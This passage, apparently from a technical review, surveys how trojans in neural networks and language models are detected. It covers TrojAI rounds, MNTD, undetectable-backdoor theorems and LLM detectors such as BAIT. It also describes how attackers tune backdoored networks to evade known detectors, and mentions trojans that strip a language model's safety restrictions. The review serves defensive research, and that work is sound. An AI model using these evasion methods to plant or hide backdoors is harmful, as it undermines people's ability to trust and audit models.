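The main version of the linear classifier scored 0.52, and none of the changes that had helped it in other rounds made a real difference. All seven versions also had a worse cross-entropy than the 0.69 of a detector that always answers 0.5, because they were often confidently wrong.

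A few explanations can be at least partly ruled out. Object detection itself isn't the problem, because the same classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on the object detectors of round 10. The number of reference models probably isn't either, because round 13 had 121 of them across three architectures, and the classifier scored 0.97 on round 15, a language round with 120 across three. The arbitrary order of neurons isn't the cause, since TrojAI built its object detectors from public pretrained models, as Reese and colleagues explain. The most likely cause is still the change between training and test networks.

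An AUC of 0.52 means that the detector ranked trojaned networks above clean ones barely more often than chance, so a new threshold would not have helped. The weights that separated clean from trojaned networks in the training set did not separate them in the test set.

Trigger inversion, the successful method, depends much less on training on similar trojans, but it still relies somewhat on reference models. SRI's TopoTrigger reconstructs possible triggers, then uses a trained classifier to decide from their shape, colour and effect whether they are real. Reese and colleagues report that TopoTrigger's accuracy on the early image rounds rose by about 10 points with each tenfold increase in training networks. Still, on new networks it is easier to classify whether a patch looks like a deliberate trigger than to recognise which weights a trojan changes.

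In each of the milder tests, one team built both the reference models and the suspects and changed one thing between them. In the Fashion-MNIST swap, the trigger changed but the clean networks didn't, and the sorted classifier did well. In round 13, the clean networks changed too, and Huster and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive to major changes in the distributions of both clean and trojaned networks. A defender who checks a stranger's network is in a situation closer to round 13, because the stranger's data, training recipe and trigger are all likely to be new.

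Some results are less discouraging. The ICSI statistics kept some signal, with an AUC of 0.75, perhaps because a coarse summary of a layer changes less between collections than individual weights do. MNTD has also worked despite one change that affects clean networks, as its reference models had far less training data than the networks it was testing. And round 13 is only one round, and it altered triggers and distributions together, so we can't tell which change hurt detection. But its results agree with an earlier NIST test, which ran detectors from TrojAI's early image rounds on each other's networks and found that most did well only on networks from their own round.

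### Does a larger network hide a trojan better?

Huster and colleagues and Reese and colleagues both suspect that weight analysis becomes harder as networks grow, and they give the same reason. A small network needs nearly all its weights for a demanding task, so training has to change some of them noticeably to add a trojan. A large network has weights to spare on an easy task, so training can spread the trojan over many small changes.

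Suppose, for example, that a trojan has to raise the target class's score by 10 and that N weights contribute equally, so each must change by 10/N. Suppose also that each weight varies between clean networks with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 weights, each changes by 0.1, or two standard deviations, which is suspicious even in a single weight. With 10,000 weights, each changes by 0.001, or 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in any one weight.

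A classifier can still add the changes up. The trojan shifts the sum of the weights by 10 in both cases, while the normal variation of the sum grows with the square root of N, from 0.5 for 100 weights to 5 for 10,000. The ratio of shift to variation falls from 20 to 2, which lowers the AUC from almost 1.0 to about 0.92. If the classifier keeps only 1,000 of the 10,000 weights, as the linear classifier does with its features, the ratio is about 0.63 and the AUC about 0.67. These figures assume that the direction in which each weight moves is already known, but a real classifier has to learn it from a limited number of reference models.

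The example assumes that training spreads the trojan evenly across the weights, but a network with many spare weights could learn a trigger in only a few of them.

The clearest evidence on network size comes from Reese and colleagues, who show that the ICSI team's detection accuracy fell as networks got larger, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger. But they advise caution. Larger networks yield more features, so the detector needs more reference models to avoid overfitting, and it will do worse on large networks even if their trojans are equally visible. Different architectures are also hard to compare, since ResNet-type networks may show clearer signs of a trojan than VGG-type ones at any size. Separating these effects would require varying the width of a single architecture while keeping the number of features and reference models fixed.

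Other results are mixed. In round 9, the linear classifier did better on question-answering networks based on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT models than on those based on RoBERTa, which fits the argument. MNTD's results are weaker evidence for it. The three architectures with the fewest parameters in their standard form (MobileNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-121) averaged 87.9 and the three larger ones 82.4, but with 32 suspects per architecture the difference could be chance. Two results go against the argument. DFBScanner missed a third of the trojaned small CNNs on CIFAR-10, a larger share than for any larger architecture that Yu and colleagues single out. In round 11, the unsorted linear classifier scored lowest on MobileNet, the smallest of the three architectures.

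The argument concerns capacity relative to the task, so network size alone isn't quite the right test. The Trojan Detection Challenge allows a better one because its organisers used ResNet-18 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder task with ten times as many classes. The unsorted linear classifier scored 0.71 on the CIFAR-10 networks and 1.00 on the CIFAR-100 networks, as the capacity argument predicts. However, the two sets of networks also differ in other ways, such as the size of the last layer. After sorting, both scores are 1.00, so any spare capacity in the CIFAR-10 networks didn't stop a better detector from finding the trojans.

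NIST researchers in TrojAI tried to measure directly how much of its capacity a network uses. Reese and colleagues describe running images through the network and recording, for each unit of the computation, whether each output is positive. A unit's utilization is the number of different on-off patterns divided by the number of possible ones. In one 64-channel convolutional layer of a large ResNet, 2,500 images of one traffic sign produced 5,366,576 different patterns out of 2⁶⁴ possible ones, a utilization of about 3 in 10 trillion.

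This number can't show how much room there is for a trojan. With 56 × 56 positions per image, 2,500 images can produce at most 7.84 million patterns, so the utilization would be tiny for any network. The NIST researchers also define an entropy-based version, which compares the logarithms. For this layer it can be at most 22.4 bits out of 64, or 35%, which is a more useful scale. They assume that a trojan raises the utilization of some units, because the network has to represent a hidden class as well as the normal ones.

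Simulations with very small networks, trained on patterns of dots, gave another reason to expect trojans to be harder to detect in large networks. The same data can lead to several different solutions, especially in networks with unused capacity. Clean networks would then differ more from one another, making a trojan harder to distinguish from normal variation. In the same simulations, the last layers contained less information about trojans than the other layers. This is surprising because Fields and colleagues found a clear trojan signature in the last layer of full-sized image classifiers, and it may not hold beyond the toy networks.

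Spare capacity probably weakens weight analysis, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Huster and colleagues therefore suggest making networks no larger than their task requires, as a defence. Only the developer can do this, so a buyer has to judge the network as it is.

### From images to language

Moving a detector to another domain can mean applying the same method to new reference models, or taking a detector trained on image networks and running it on language networks.

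A detection method can often be reused in a new domain if the detector is retrained, though this takes work. The best example is the linear classifier, which Huster and colleagues retrained for images, language and game-playing agents without extensively reworking the procedure. Most other methods needed more changes. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works well in one domain often fails in another, and that teams had to do significant work for each new domain even when they kept the same general approach. Weight statistics, for example, need new features and settings because trojans leave different traces in different architectures.

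Detectors usually couldn't be tested on networks for a different task or kind of data, because each detector was specialised for one task and one kind of data. For example, MNTD queries image networks with images, which a language network can't take as input.

In response, NIST deliberately released fewer labelled networks in later TrojAI rounds, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned. The aim was to encourage detectors that work in general and need only a small adjustment for each new kind of network. A meta-classifier can't learn much from two examples, so rounds of this kind favour methods that use knowledge gained elsewhere or search each suspect network for a trigger.

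## Do the detectors hold against an attacker who knows them?

In most of the tests so far, the attackers built their trojans without regard to the detector. A real attacker may know which method the defender uses, for instance because a model repository announces it, and may even have the trained detector, with its queries and weights. Knowing the method is enough to look for trojans it misses. For example, an attacker can hide a trojan from DFBScanner by reusing a clean network's last layer. An attacker who has the trained detector can also test a trojaned network against it before releasing the network.

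### When the attacker has the detector

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD against an attacker who knew its ten queries and every weight of its meta-classifier. The attacker built trojaned networks to get a low score, and these networks always evaded detection. Their accuracy on clean inputs and their attack success rate hardly fell. Kolouri and colleagues ran the same kind of test on litmus patterns and got the same result.

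These detectors reduce a network to one score, so an attacker who can compute the score only has to keep it low to evade detection.

Kolouri and colleagues also examined the networks' outputs on the ten patterns before the classifier combined them. The outputs of clean, ordinary trojaned and adapted trojaned networks still formed clearly different groups. The attacker had shifted the outputs enough to change the classifier's verdict, but they still did not look like a clean network's.

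A simplified detector with two outputs shows how this can happen. It adds the outputs and flags any network whose total is above 5. Clean networks give about (2, 2), a total of 4, and trojaned networks give about (4, 2), a total of 6. An attacker who lowers the second output to 0 gets (4, 0), which also totals 4 and passes. But no clean network gives (4, 0). A second classifier that used the difference between the two outputs would get 0 for clean networks, 2 for ordinary trojaned ones and 4 for adapted ones.

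Kolouri and colleagues conclude that a defender could harden the method with a more complex classifier or more varied reference models. Their evidence is limited to a plot of the three groups, with no detection score. The plot uses directions chosen to separate the groups, and a defender needs examples of adapted networks to find such directions. An attacker who obtained the improved classifier could also adapt again.

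### A detector with random weights

Xu and colleagues went further and built a second version of their detector, MNTD-robust, for an attacker who knows the whole method. It works in three steps:

1. The defender draws the meta-classifier's weights at random from a normal distribution.
2. They tune the queries on the reference models as before, but leave the meta-classifier's weights at their random values.
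3. They run the tuned queries through the suspect network and score its outputs with the random meta-classifier.

A classifier with fixed random weights can work because the queries are tuned to suit it. The classifier scores a network from its outputs, and the tuning looks for queries that make this score high for trojaned networks and low for clean ones. Ten CIFAR-10 queries have 30,720 adjustable pixel values, so the tuning has a lot of freedom. Different random weights lead to different queries, and the attacker knows neither the weights nor the queries.

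The defender can draw new weights for each suspect network or use one draw for a whole batch. Redrawing is practical because most of the computation goes into the reference models, which the defender trains once and reuses. On digits, if a redraw takes about as long as training the original meta-classifier, a hundred redraws would take three and a half hours.

To test MNTD-robust, Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker would copy the method. The attacker draws random weights, tunes queries for them, and builds a trojaned network that this copy of the detector classifies as clean. The defender then checks the network with a detector that uses different random weights. The table gives AUC times 100.

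| Task and attack | Plain MNTD, ordinary trojans | MNTD-robust, ordinary trojans | MNTD-robust, adapted trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, modification | 99.77 | 99.37 | 88.54 |
| Digits, blending | 99.99 | 99.54 | 81.86 |
| Photographs, modification | 91.95 | 96.97 | 94.83 |
| Photographs, blending | 95.45 | 84.39 | 75.60 |
| Speech, modification | 99.90 | 96.61 | 88.86 |
| Speech, blending | 99.83 | 91.88 | 90.45 |
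| Electricity, modification | 98.10 | 99.92 | 97.27 |
| Electricity, blending | 99.98 | 99.97 | 88.79 |
| Film reviews, added words | 89.23 | 96.81 | 94.78 |
| Average | 97.1 | 96.2 | 89.0 |

On ordinary trojans, MNTD-robust's random weights lowered scores only slightly on average, although the score for blended triggers in photographs fell by 11 points. MNTD-robust scored higher than plain MNTD on three tasks. Against trojans adapted to evade detection, it averaged 89.0, and its lowest score was 75.60.

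Xu and colleagues write that the adaptation sometimes made trojaned networks easier to detect. Their table doesn't support this, because MNTD-robust scored lower on adapted trojans than on ordinary ones in all nine tasks. For modified photographs and film reviews, its score on adapted trojans is higher only when compared with the score of a different detector, plain MNTD, on ordinary trojans.

A detector with an average AUC of 0.89 can also miss many trojaned networks. If the scores of clean and trojaned networks follow bell curves of equal width, and the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean networks, the detector would catch about 54% of the trojaned networks. At an AUC of 0.756, it would catch about 25%.

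The test covers only one strategy, in which the attacker prepares against a single random copy. An attacker could also prepare against many copies, or target what they have in common, since they all learn from similar reference models. The table has only one score per task, so it doesn't show how much detection varies between random draws, and an unlucky draw may be much worse than the average.

### Is it enough to keep the detector secret?

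Xu and colleagues say a defender can prevent the full-knowledge attack by not revealing the detector's parameters. Kolouri and colleagues call full access "often impractical" for an attacker. A company that checks the networks it downloads has no reason to publish its detector's queries, so an attacker would have to steal them.

However, secrecy protects a detector less well than it protects a password, because an attacker who guesses the wrong detector can still partly evade the real one. Xu and colleagues' attacker did this and lowered the average AUC from 96.2 to 89.0. A detector trained on public data by a published method resembles others trained the same way, so the attacker can practise on a substitute. If a repository tells uploaders whether their network passed, they can also keep trying until one does. Redrawing the detector's weights for each batch makes this feedback less useful,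 which is probably the best argument for MNTD-robust.

It is unclear how much protection the random weights add beyond secrecy, because the attacker who defeated plain MNTD had the exact detector, while the attacker who faced MNTD-robust had only a substitute. A fair comparison would test plain MNTD, with its parameters kept secret, against an attacker who also has only a substitute. Xu and colleagues don't report one.

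### Attackers who target several detectors at once

Attackers can also train trojaned networks that evade several detectors at once. Mazeika and colleagues report that, in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, three detectors reached an AUC of at most 49.3 on the best entry, compared with 94.1 on standard trojans. The organisers describe their own evasive trojans in an accompanying paper.

One of the three detectors was MNTD, which the organisers trained afresh on part of each team's submitted networks, together with clean ones, and tested on the rest. Each training set had about 160 trojaned networks, more than the 128 with which Xu and colleagues had obtained good results on digits. The evasive networks therefore defeated the method itself, and keeping its parameters secret or retraining it on examples of the attack would not have helped.

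New detectors did much better. For the competition's final round, the organisers used the evasion contest runner-up's method to train 1,000 digit networks, half of them trojaned, and participants then built detectors for them.

| Detector | AUC × 100, final round |
|---|---|
| Best two teams | 100.00 |
| Third team | 99.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 60.3 |
| MNTD | 49.8 |
| ABS, another trigger-inversion method | 49.0 |

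So the evasive trojans had left clear traces that the older detectors missed. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier on sorted weights did well on the challenge's other hard-to-detect networks, which supports the same conclusion.

The final round was easier for the defenders because they had labelled examples of the attack, which a buyer usually doesn't have, and because no attacker got to respond to the new detectors. In practice, either side may get to respond last. Before releasing a network, an attacker can study every detector published so far, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded, and defenders can scan those again with later detectors. The later scans don't help people who used the network before then.

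A defender can also run several different detectors and flag a network if any of them does. Suppose three detectors each miss 40% of adapted networks. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 6.4%. If each also flags 5% of clean networks, the combination will flag about 14%. But an attacker who knows the detectors can target all of them at once, as the competition entries did, and then the misses are no longer independent. Combining detectors helps most when the attacker doesn't know which ones the defender will use, or when they rely on very different evidence.

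Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI test team analysed ensembles of the teams' detectors. Each round's networks were made before the teams submitted detectors for it, so nobody could have adapted the networks to those detectors. This kind of analysis can show whether detectors make different mistakes, but not how well an ensemble works against an attacker who knows it. More generally, Reese and colleagues say that no single safeguard is sufficient, and recommend combining detection with checks on where data and models come from, input filters while the model is running, and continuous monitoring of its behaviour.

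### Trojans that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can trojan some networks so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from honestly trained ones, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most as a power of the size of the problem, which includes any algorithm a defender could run in practice on large networks. Better detectors therefore can't always keep up with attackers. The attacker keeps a secret key that lets them trigger the trojan by slightly changing any input.

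The first theorem covers a defender with black-box access and applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trojan acts only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. If only one 128-bit string were valid, a random guess would be right about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. A defender without the key can't find even one input on which the trojaned network differs from the original, so learned queries such as MNTD's get the same outputs from both.

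This construction does not hide the signature check in the weights, so a defender with white-box access might still find it. The second theorem rules that out for a narrower class of networks, random Fourier feature models, which have one hidden layer of fixed random weights and train only the output layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers in the hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from a clean network, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. New encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers rest on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with random features, under a different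 assumption.

The second theorem applies to meta-classifiers because training and running one is itself an efficient algorithm. Even a defender who knew the attack exactly and trained thousands of reference models with it could not get an AUC noticeably above 0.5. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, labelled examples of an evasive attack were enough to detect it, but they would not help against this attack.

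Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender can't detect every possible trojan, which is a narrower result than their conclusion that detecting trojans in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. They call their second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trojan could survive gradient descent on all the layers of a deep network, which is how most networks in use are trained. They also think that attackers who poison the training data would probably not make their trojans undetectable, because existing defences find traces of poisoning. Most of the trojans caught by the detectors in this report came from poisoned data.

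Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to deep networks. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that turns n inputs into a much smaller number m of values.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like pixel values from 0 to 255.

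Within these limits, the trojaned and honest networks are so similar statistically that even a defender with unlimited computing time can hardly distinguish them. The total variation distance between their distributions is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses its input 100-fold, this bound is 0.1, which limits the AUC of any detector to 0.595.

The key to the trojan in this theorem lets an attacker change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help someone get an altered image past a filter. Unusually for a trojan, it doesn't let the attacker choose the network's answer. Under standard assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output.

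Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the key gives the attacker no special power in the lattice-based construction of 2022. The trojan is undetectable, but someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the network at least as well as the attacker's own. They measure the power the key gives and prove that in their own construction it grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

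Other researchers have extended the white-box result to more kinds of networks, including some language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues say that a 2024 construction of this type is far from practical and requires even the honest networks to contain scrambled circuits. Two constructions from 2026 target ordinary image classifiers but have weaker guarantees, and one of those guarantees is based on experiments.

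A defender may be able to limit the damage without detecting the trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer who pays for computing power could require a proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure. The customer would also have to supply or certify the random numbers, since the attack can work by tampering with those alone. A defender can also average the network's answers over many slightly noisy copies of each input, which neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and stronger noise makes the network less accurate.

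### When is detection possible in principle?

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They prove that no detector can work against all attackers without some knowledge of them, except when the data can take only very few different values. A successful detector must therefore rely on assumptions about the attacker, stated or not. MNTD builds in such assumptions through its trojaned reference models, and it did much worse without them. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations.

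Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier problem, precisely because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown how hard it is to judge a network by itself. Their defender also receives one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker picks an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
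2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a trojaned function f\* that gives a different answer from f on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker knew it when choosing f, they could start with a function that already has an exception at x\* and "trojan" it by moving the exception elsewhere. The defender then could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

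If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, a measure of how flexible the class is. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. They run the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, use the results to predict what its answer on the given input should be, and compare the prediction with its actual answer. They repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote.

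For example, if d is 100 and ε is one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input that the trojan changed, and voting across samples makes up for those cases. The prediction method errs at most 0.05% of the time. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 99.85% of the games.

This prediction method takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large problems. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, but that none exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size if one-way functions and a strong method for scrambling programs exist. A neural network can imitate any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can cover all neural networks. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks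 may be easier to defend.

Defence takes little computation for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When all inputs are equally likely, an input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular answer 20 questions deep. To change the answer on so few inputs, the attacker has to put the trigger on a very deep branch of the trojaned tree, unless it was already on one in the original. The defender counts the questions and rejects the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than using the tree once. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers.

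## Do the detectors carry over to transformers and large language models?

Most of the detectors described so far were built for image classifiers, but defenders today often have to check language models. These are usually transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to let each position in the input draw information from other positions. Language models differ from image classifiers in ways that matter for detection. Their inputs are discrete, their outputs can be open-ended, they can have billions of weights, and most started as copies of a few public models.

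### Queries made of words

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that many text classifiers build on, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Training can improve a learned image query by changing each pixel slightly, but no token lies halfway between "good" and "bad". Trying every combination isn't practical either, since BERT's vocabulary allows about 930 million two-token sequences.

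Xu and colleagues avoided the problem in MNTD's film-review test by tuning the queries as embedding vectors. A word can't be partly transparent, so the test had no blended trojans, and each trojan inserted a random phrase of one or two words at a random place. Reviews have only two classes, so ten queries gave the meta-classifier 20 numbers instead of the 100 it got for photographs. Either difference may have contributed to the AUC of 0.89, MNTD's lowest score in that set of tests. The tuned vectors may not correspond to any word, and they work only on networks with the same embedding layout.

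TrojAI's trigger-inversion teams had the same problem, because they also search for inputs by following gradients. Reese and colleagues describe two solutions from the team led by Purdue University. The first, PICCOLO, replaces each unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and rewrites the network's first steps so that gradients can flow through them. The optimiser then shifts probability towards words that cause misclassification. PICCOLO flags the network if it is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 networks from three TrojAI rounds and on two newer attacks, its AUC was around 0.9.

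The second method, DBS, feeds the network a weighted average of all the token embeddings. Token i has an adjustable score zᵢ and gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is called the temperature. With two tokens that score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, a blend that matches no real word. At a temperature of 0.1 the first token gets more than 0.9999, so the blend is practically that token. Starting at a low temperature makes the search get stuck on tokens that don't work well, so DBS changes the temperature as it goes and narrows the search gradually.

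MNTD could in principle use this technique. Its queries would then end up as real text, which a defender could send to a model without needing access to its embedding layer. These queries would probably separate clean from trojaned networks less well than free vectors, because the optimiser would have fewer inputs to choose from.

### Outputs of different shapes

MNTD's feature vector also assumes that every network outputs the same short list of class probabilities. A sentiment classifier gives one set of scores per text. A named-entity recognizer, which marks the names of people, places and so on, gives one set per token. A question-answering network typically scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer. A meta-classifier for one of these tasks can't take outputs from networks trained for another.

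TABDet, a task-agnostic detector that Reese and colleagues describe, solves this by pooling the final-layer scores into quantiles. For example, a network that produces 2 scores and one that produces 180 can both be summarised by five numbers: the smallest value, the three quartiles and the largest value. One classifier can then learn from networks for all three tasks, and Reese and colleagues report that it detected trojans better than detectors made for a single task. Pooling discards the information about which token or class each score belonged to, much as sorting weights discards which neuron each belonged to.

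TABDet learns from the networks' responses to triggered inputs. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so they insert candidate triggers into clean text and hope that some are close enough to the real one. MNTD avoids this step by learning its queries from the reference models.

A generative language model is harder still because it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and does so again for each token it writes. With a vocabulary of BERT's size, ten queries would give 305,220 numbers for the first token alone. Those numbers may contain no sign of a trojan that only shows in the fifth sentence.

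### Round 9 and round 15

Before it reached large language models, TrojAI tested detectors on smaller transformers that classify text. Round 9, from January 2022, combined three tasks (named-entity recognition, sentiment classification and question answering) with three architectures (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Electra). Reese and colleagues title their analysis of this round "Summarization", but the dataset's name, "nlp-summary", more likely refers to a summary of the earlier language rounds.

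Huster and colleagues' linear classifier on raw weights reached an average AUC of only 0.77 in this round, even when its training data included the round's test networks.

Round 15 consisted only of question answering, again with three architectures. The table puts the AUCs from the two rounds side by side.

| Detector | Round 9 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on weights | 0.77 (average, with added networks) | 0.97 |
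| SRI, histograms of weights and eigenvalues | 0.77 | n/a |
| ICSI, weight statistics | n/a | 0.95 |
| Indiana University, trigger inversion | 0.75 | n/a |
| SRI, trigger inversion | 0.85 | n/a |
| Purdue, trigger inversion | 0.92 | n/a |
| Best rival of the linear classifier | n/a | 0.99 |

Training set size, task difficulty and subtraction of the pretrained weights don't explain the gap between the two rounds. Round 15 had about 40 training networks per architecture, fewer than each classifier had in the enlarged round 9 set. Its task, question answering, was the hardest of the three for the linear classifier in round 9. Subtracting the pretrained weights helped in round 15, but the classifier scored 0.90 there without it.

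Round 15 may have contained trojans that were easier to find, since several methods did very well on it. This is a guess, because the two sources don't compare how the trojans in the two rounds were made. The two rounds' results do show that success on one set of transformers does little to predict success on another, even for the same task.

Reese and colleagues also studied what made networks in round 9 hard to judge. They compared the accuracy of 25 submitted detectors on different groups of networks. These detectors had met a minimum standard, and their average AUC was 0.88. Neither the task nor the architecture made a noticeable difference. On question answering, however, the linear classifier did worse on RoBERTa than on the two simpler architectures. More than half of the 25 detectors came from the Purdue-led team, which relied on trigger inversion, so large networks may be a problem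 mainly for weight analysis.

The kind of trigger mattered much more. The detectors averaged 32% accuracy on networks with a phrase trigger for named-entity recognition and 86% on the rest. Every network in the first group was trojaned, so the detectors called about two-thirds of them clean. Phrase triggers in sentiment classification were also difficult, with 66% accuracy.

Detectors had a similar weak spot in an earlier round, from May 2021, on named-entity recognition. The 16 qualifying detectors averaged 47% accuracy on networks with one type of word trigger and 90% on the others. They also did worse on triggers that work only at certain places in the text (74%) than on triggers that work anywhere (88%). Detectors can therefore average an AUC of about 0.9 on a round and still miss one type of trojan more than half the time.

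### Attention that drifts to the trigger

Detectors can look for trojans in a transformer's attention, which most image classifiers don't have. For each token, an attention head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the tokens in the text, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In "The film was dull", a head might give "dull" most of the weight for "film".

Reese and colleagues summarise a study of trojaned BERT models in which attention moved to the trigger token regardless of the surrounding text. The study's researchers call this effect attention focus drifting. They examined it partly by pruning attention heads, and they propose using it to distinguish trojaned BERT models from clean ones.

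This explains how a trojan can override an otherwise ordinary sentence, and it is more specific than the short cuts Zheng and colleagues found in image networks. However, the drift appears when the input contains the trigger, so a defender who has only clean text must first generate candidate triggers, and the result depends on how good they are. Reese and colleagues give no detection scores for the method. An attacker who knows about it could also try to penalise the drift during training.

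### The last-layer signature on text

Fields and colleagues found that trojaned image classifiers have an unusually high average in the target class's row of the last layer. Their outlier test can't detect this signature in a text classifier with only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. The gap between the two largest row averages is then also the range of all of them, so the test's Q statistic is always 1. The test needs at least three classes to be informative.

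Language transformers usually lack the ReLU before the last layer that the signature depends on, as do the vision transformers on which the row averages failed. Generative models add another difficulty because their last layer has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A trojan that makes the model write a particular sentence would spread its effect over the rows for all the tokens in that sentence, and ordinary text uses those rows too.

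### Large language models in TrojAI

TrojAI added large language models near the end of the programme. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team made all of them by fine-tuning public models, because training even a small one from scratch would have taken too much computation. The two detection rounds that followed had very different results.

The first round, from April 2024, used Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights that the test team had fine-tuned. The round had only 12 models, according to its analysis. In the trojaned ones, both the trigger and the target were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00, neither by analysing weights.

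Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for the target instead of the trigger. A generative model predicts each token from the ones before it, so training on a trojan's target sentence also teaches the model to continue that sentence once it has begun. The Purdue team proved, under certain assumptions, that this link survives even when the trigger is absent. BAIT uses it in these steps:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts that have nothing to do with each other.
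2. Pick a token from the vocabulary and append it to every prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
4. If one token stands out, append it too and repeat. If none does, go back and try another first token.
5. Flag the model if some sequence keeps a high average probability to its end.

One of the targets in Purdue's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" If a clean model continues "Michael" after a question about cooking and after a question about tax, the next word will depend on the question, while the trojaned model tends to produce the same sentence after both. The average over a small number of prompts is noisy, so BAIT follows several of the most probable tokens at each step and drops sequences the model is too uncertain about.

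The search over first tokens is feasible because the number of predictions grows in proportion to the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step takes 640,000 predictions. Trying every five-token trigger would take more than 10²² predictions for each prompt.

SRI's detector also looks for text that the model has memorised. It splits a candidate sequence into a beginning x and an ending y, and computes

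MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

The fraction compares how often the two parts occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the model gives an ending a probability of 0.9 after one beginning, but one in a million on average. The fraction is then 900,000, and its natural logarithm is about 13.7. For unrelated parts, the logarithm would be 0. The SRI team generated candidate sequences heuristically and flagged models that produced one with a suspiciously high score.

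Both methods need the trojaned model to have memorized a fixed piece of text, and the random target sentences in this round met that need. Their two perfect scores are therefore not independent evidence that trojans in language models are easy to find. The sample was also only 12 models. If six were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence).

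### More models, and a round that nobody solved

The Purdue team tested BAIT more broadly, on 125 models in all. These included the 12 from TrojAI and 110 open models that the team fine-tuned from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma), each with 7 to 8 billion weights. Half of the 110 were trojaned, mostly with composite trojans, which act only when one trigger is in the system prompt and another is in the user's message. The last three were closed models that the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface.

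BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods that the team had adapted to the task. When TrojAI revised its April round, BAIT scored 1.00 on the first attempt without new tuning. These results come from the detector's developers, who also made most of the models, and Reese and colleagues do not give BAIT's false-alarm rate. With roughly 60 clean models in the collection, even a test with no false alarms could only show that the rate is below about 5%.

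The second TrojAI round, from October 2024, used instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. Every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Always answering 0.5 would have given a cross-entropy of about 0.69, so the submissions were confidently wrong fairly often. The test team decided that the scores were too poor to analyse, and Reese and colleagues don't explain what made the round so much harder.

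One possible reason is that not every trojan has a fixed target sentence. Reese and colleagues describe an attack by Grimes and colleagues that edits a language model's weights so that a topic, such as computer science, becomes the trigger. The hidden behaviour can be just as general, such as dropping the model's safety restrictions. A search for a trigger word would find none, because any text on the topic activates the trojan. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to reconstruct, because the model gives a different answer each time. It is unclear whether the October round contained trojans of this kind.

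### Seven billion weights, twelve models

In their executive summary, Reese and colleagues conclude that the traces of a trojan in the weights become statistically insignificant in large, complex networks, and that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The first claim is plausible and fits the ICSI team's finding that accuracy tended to be lower in larger networks. But none of the weight-analysis scores in the report by Reese and colleagues comes from a large language model round. For those models, the evidence is only that nobody showed weight analysis working, which is weaker than a series of failed attempts.

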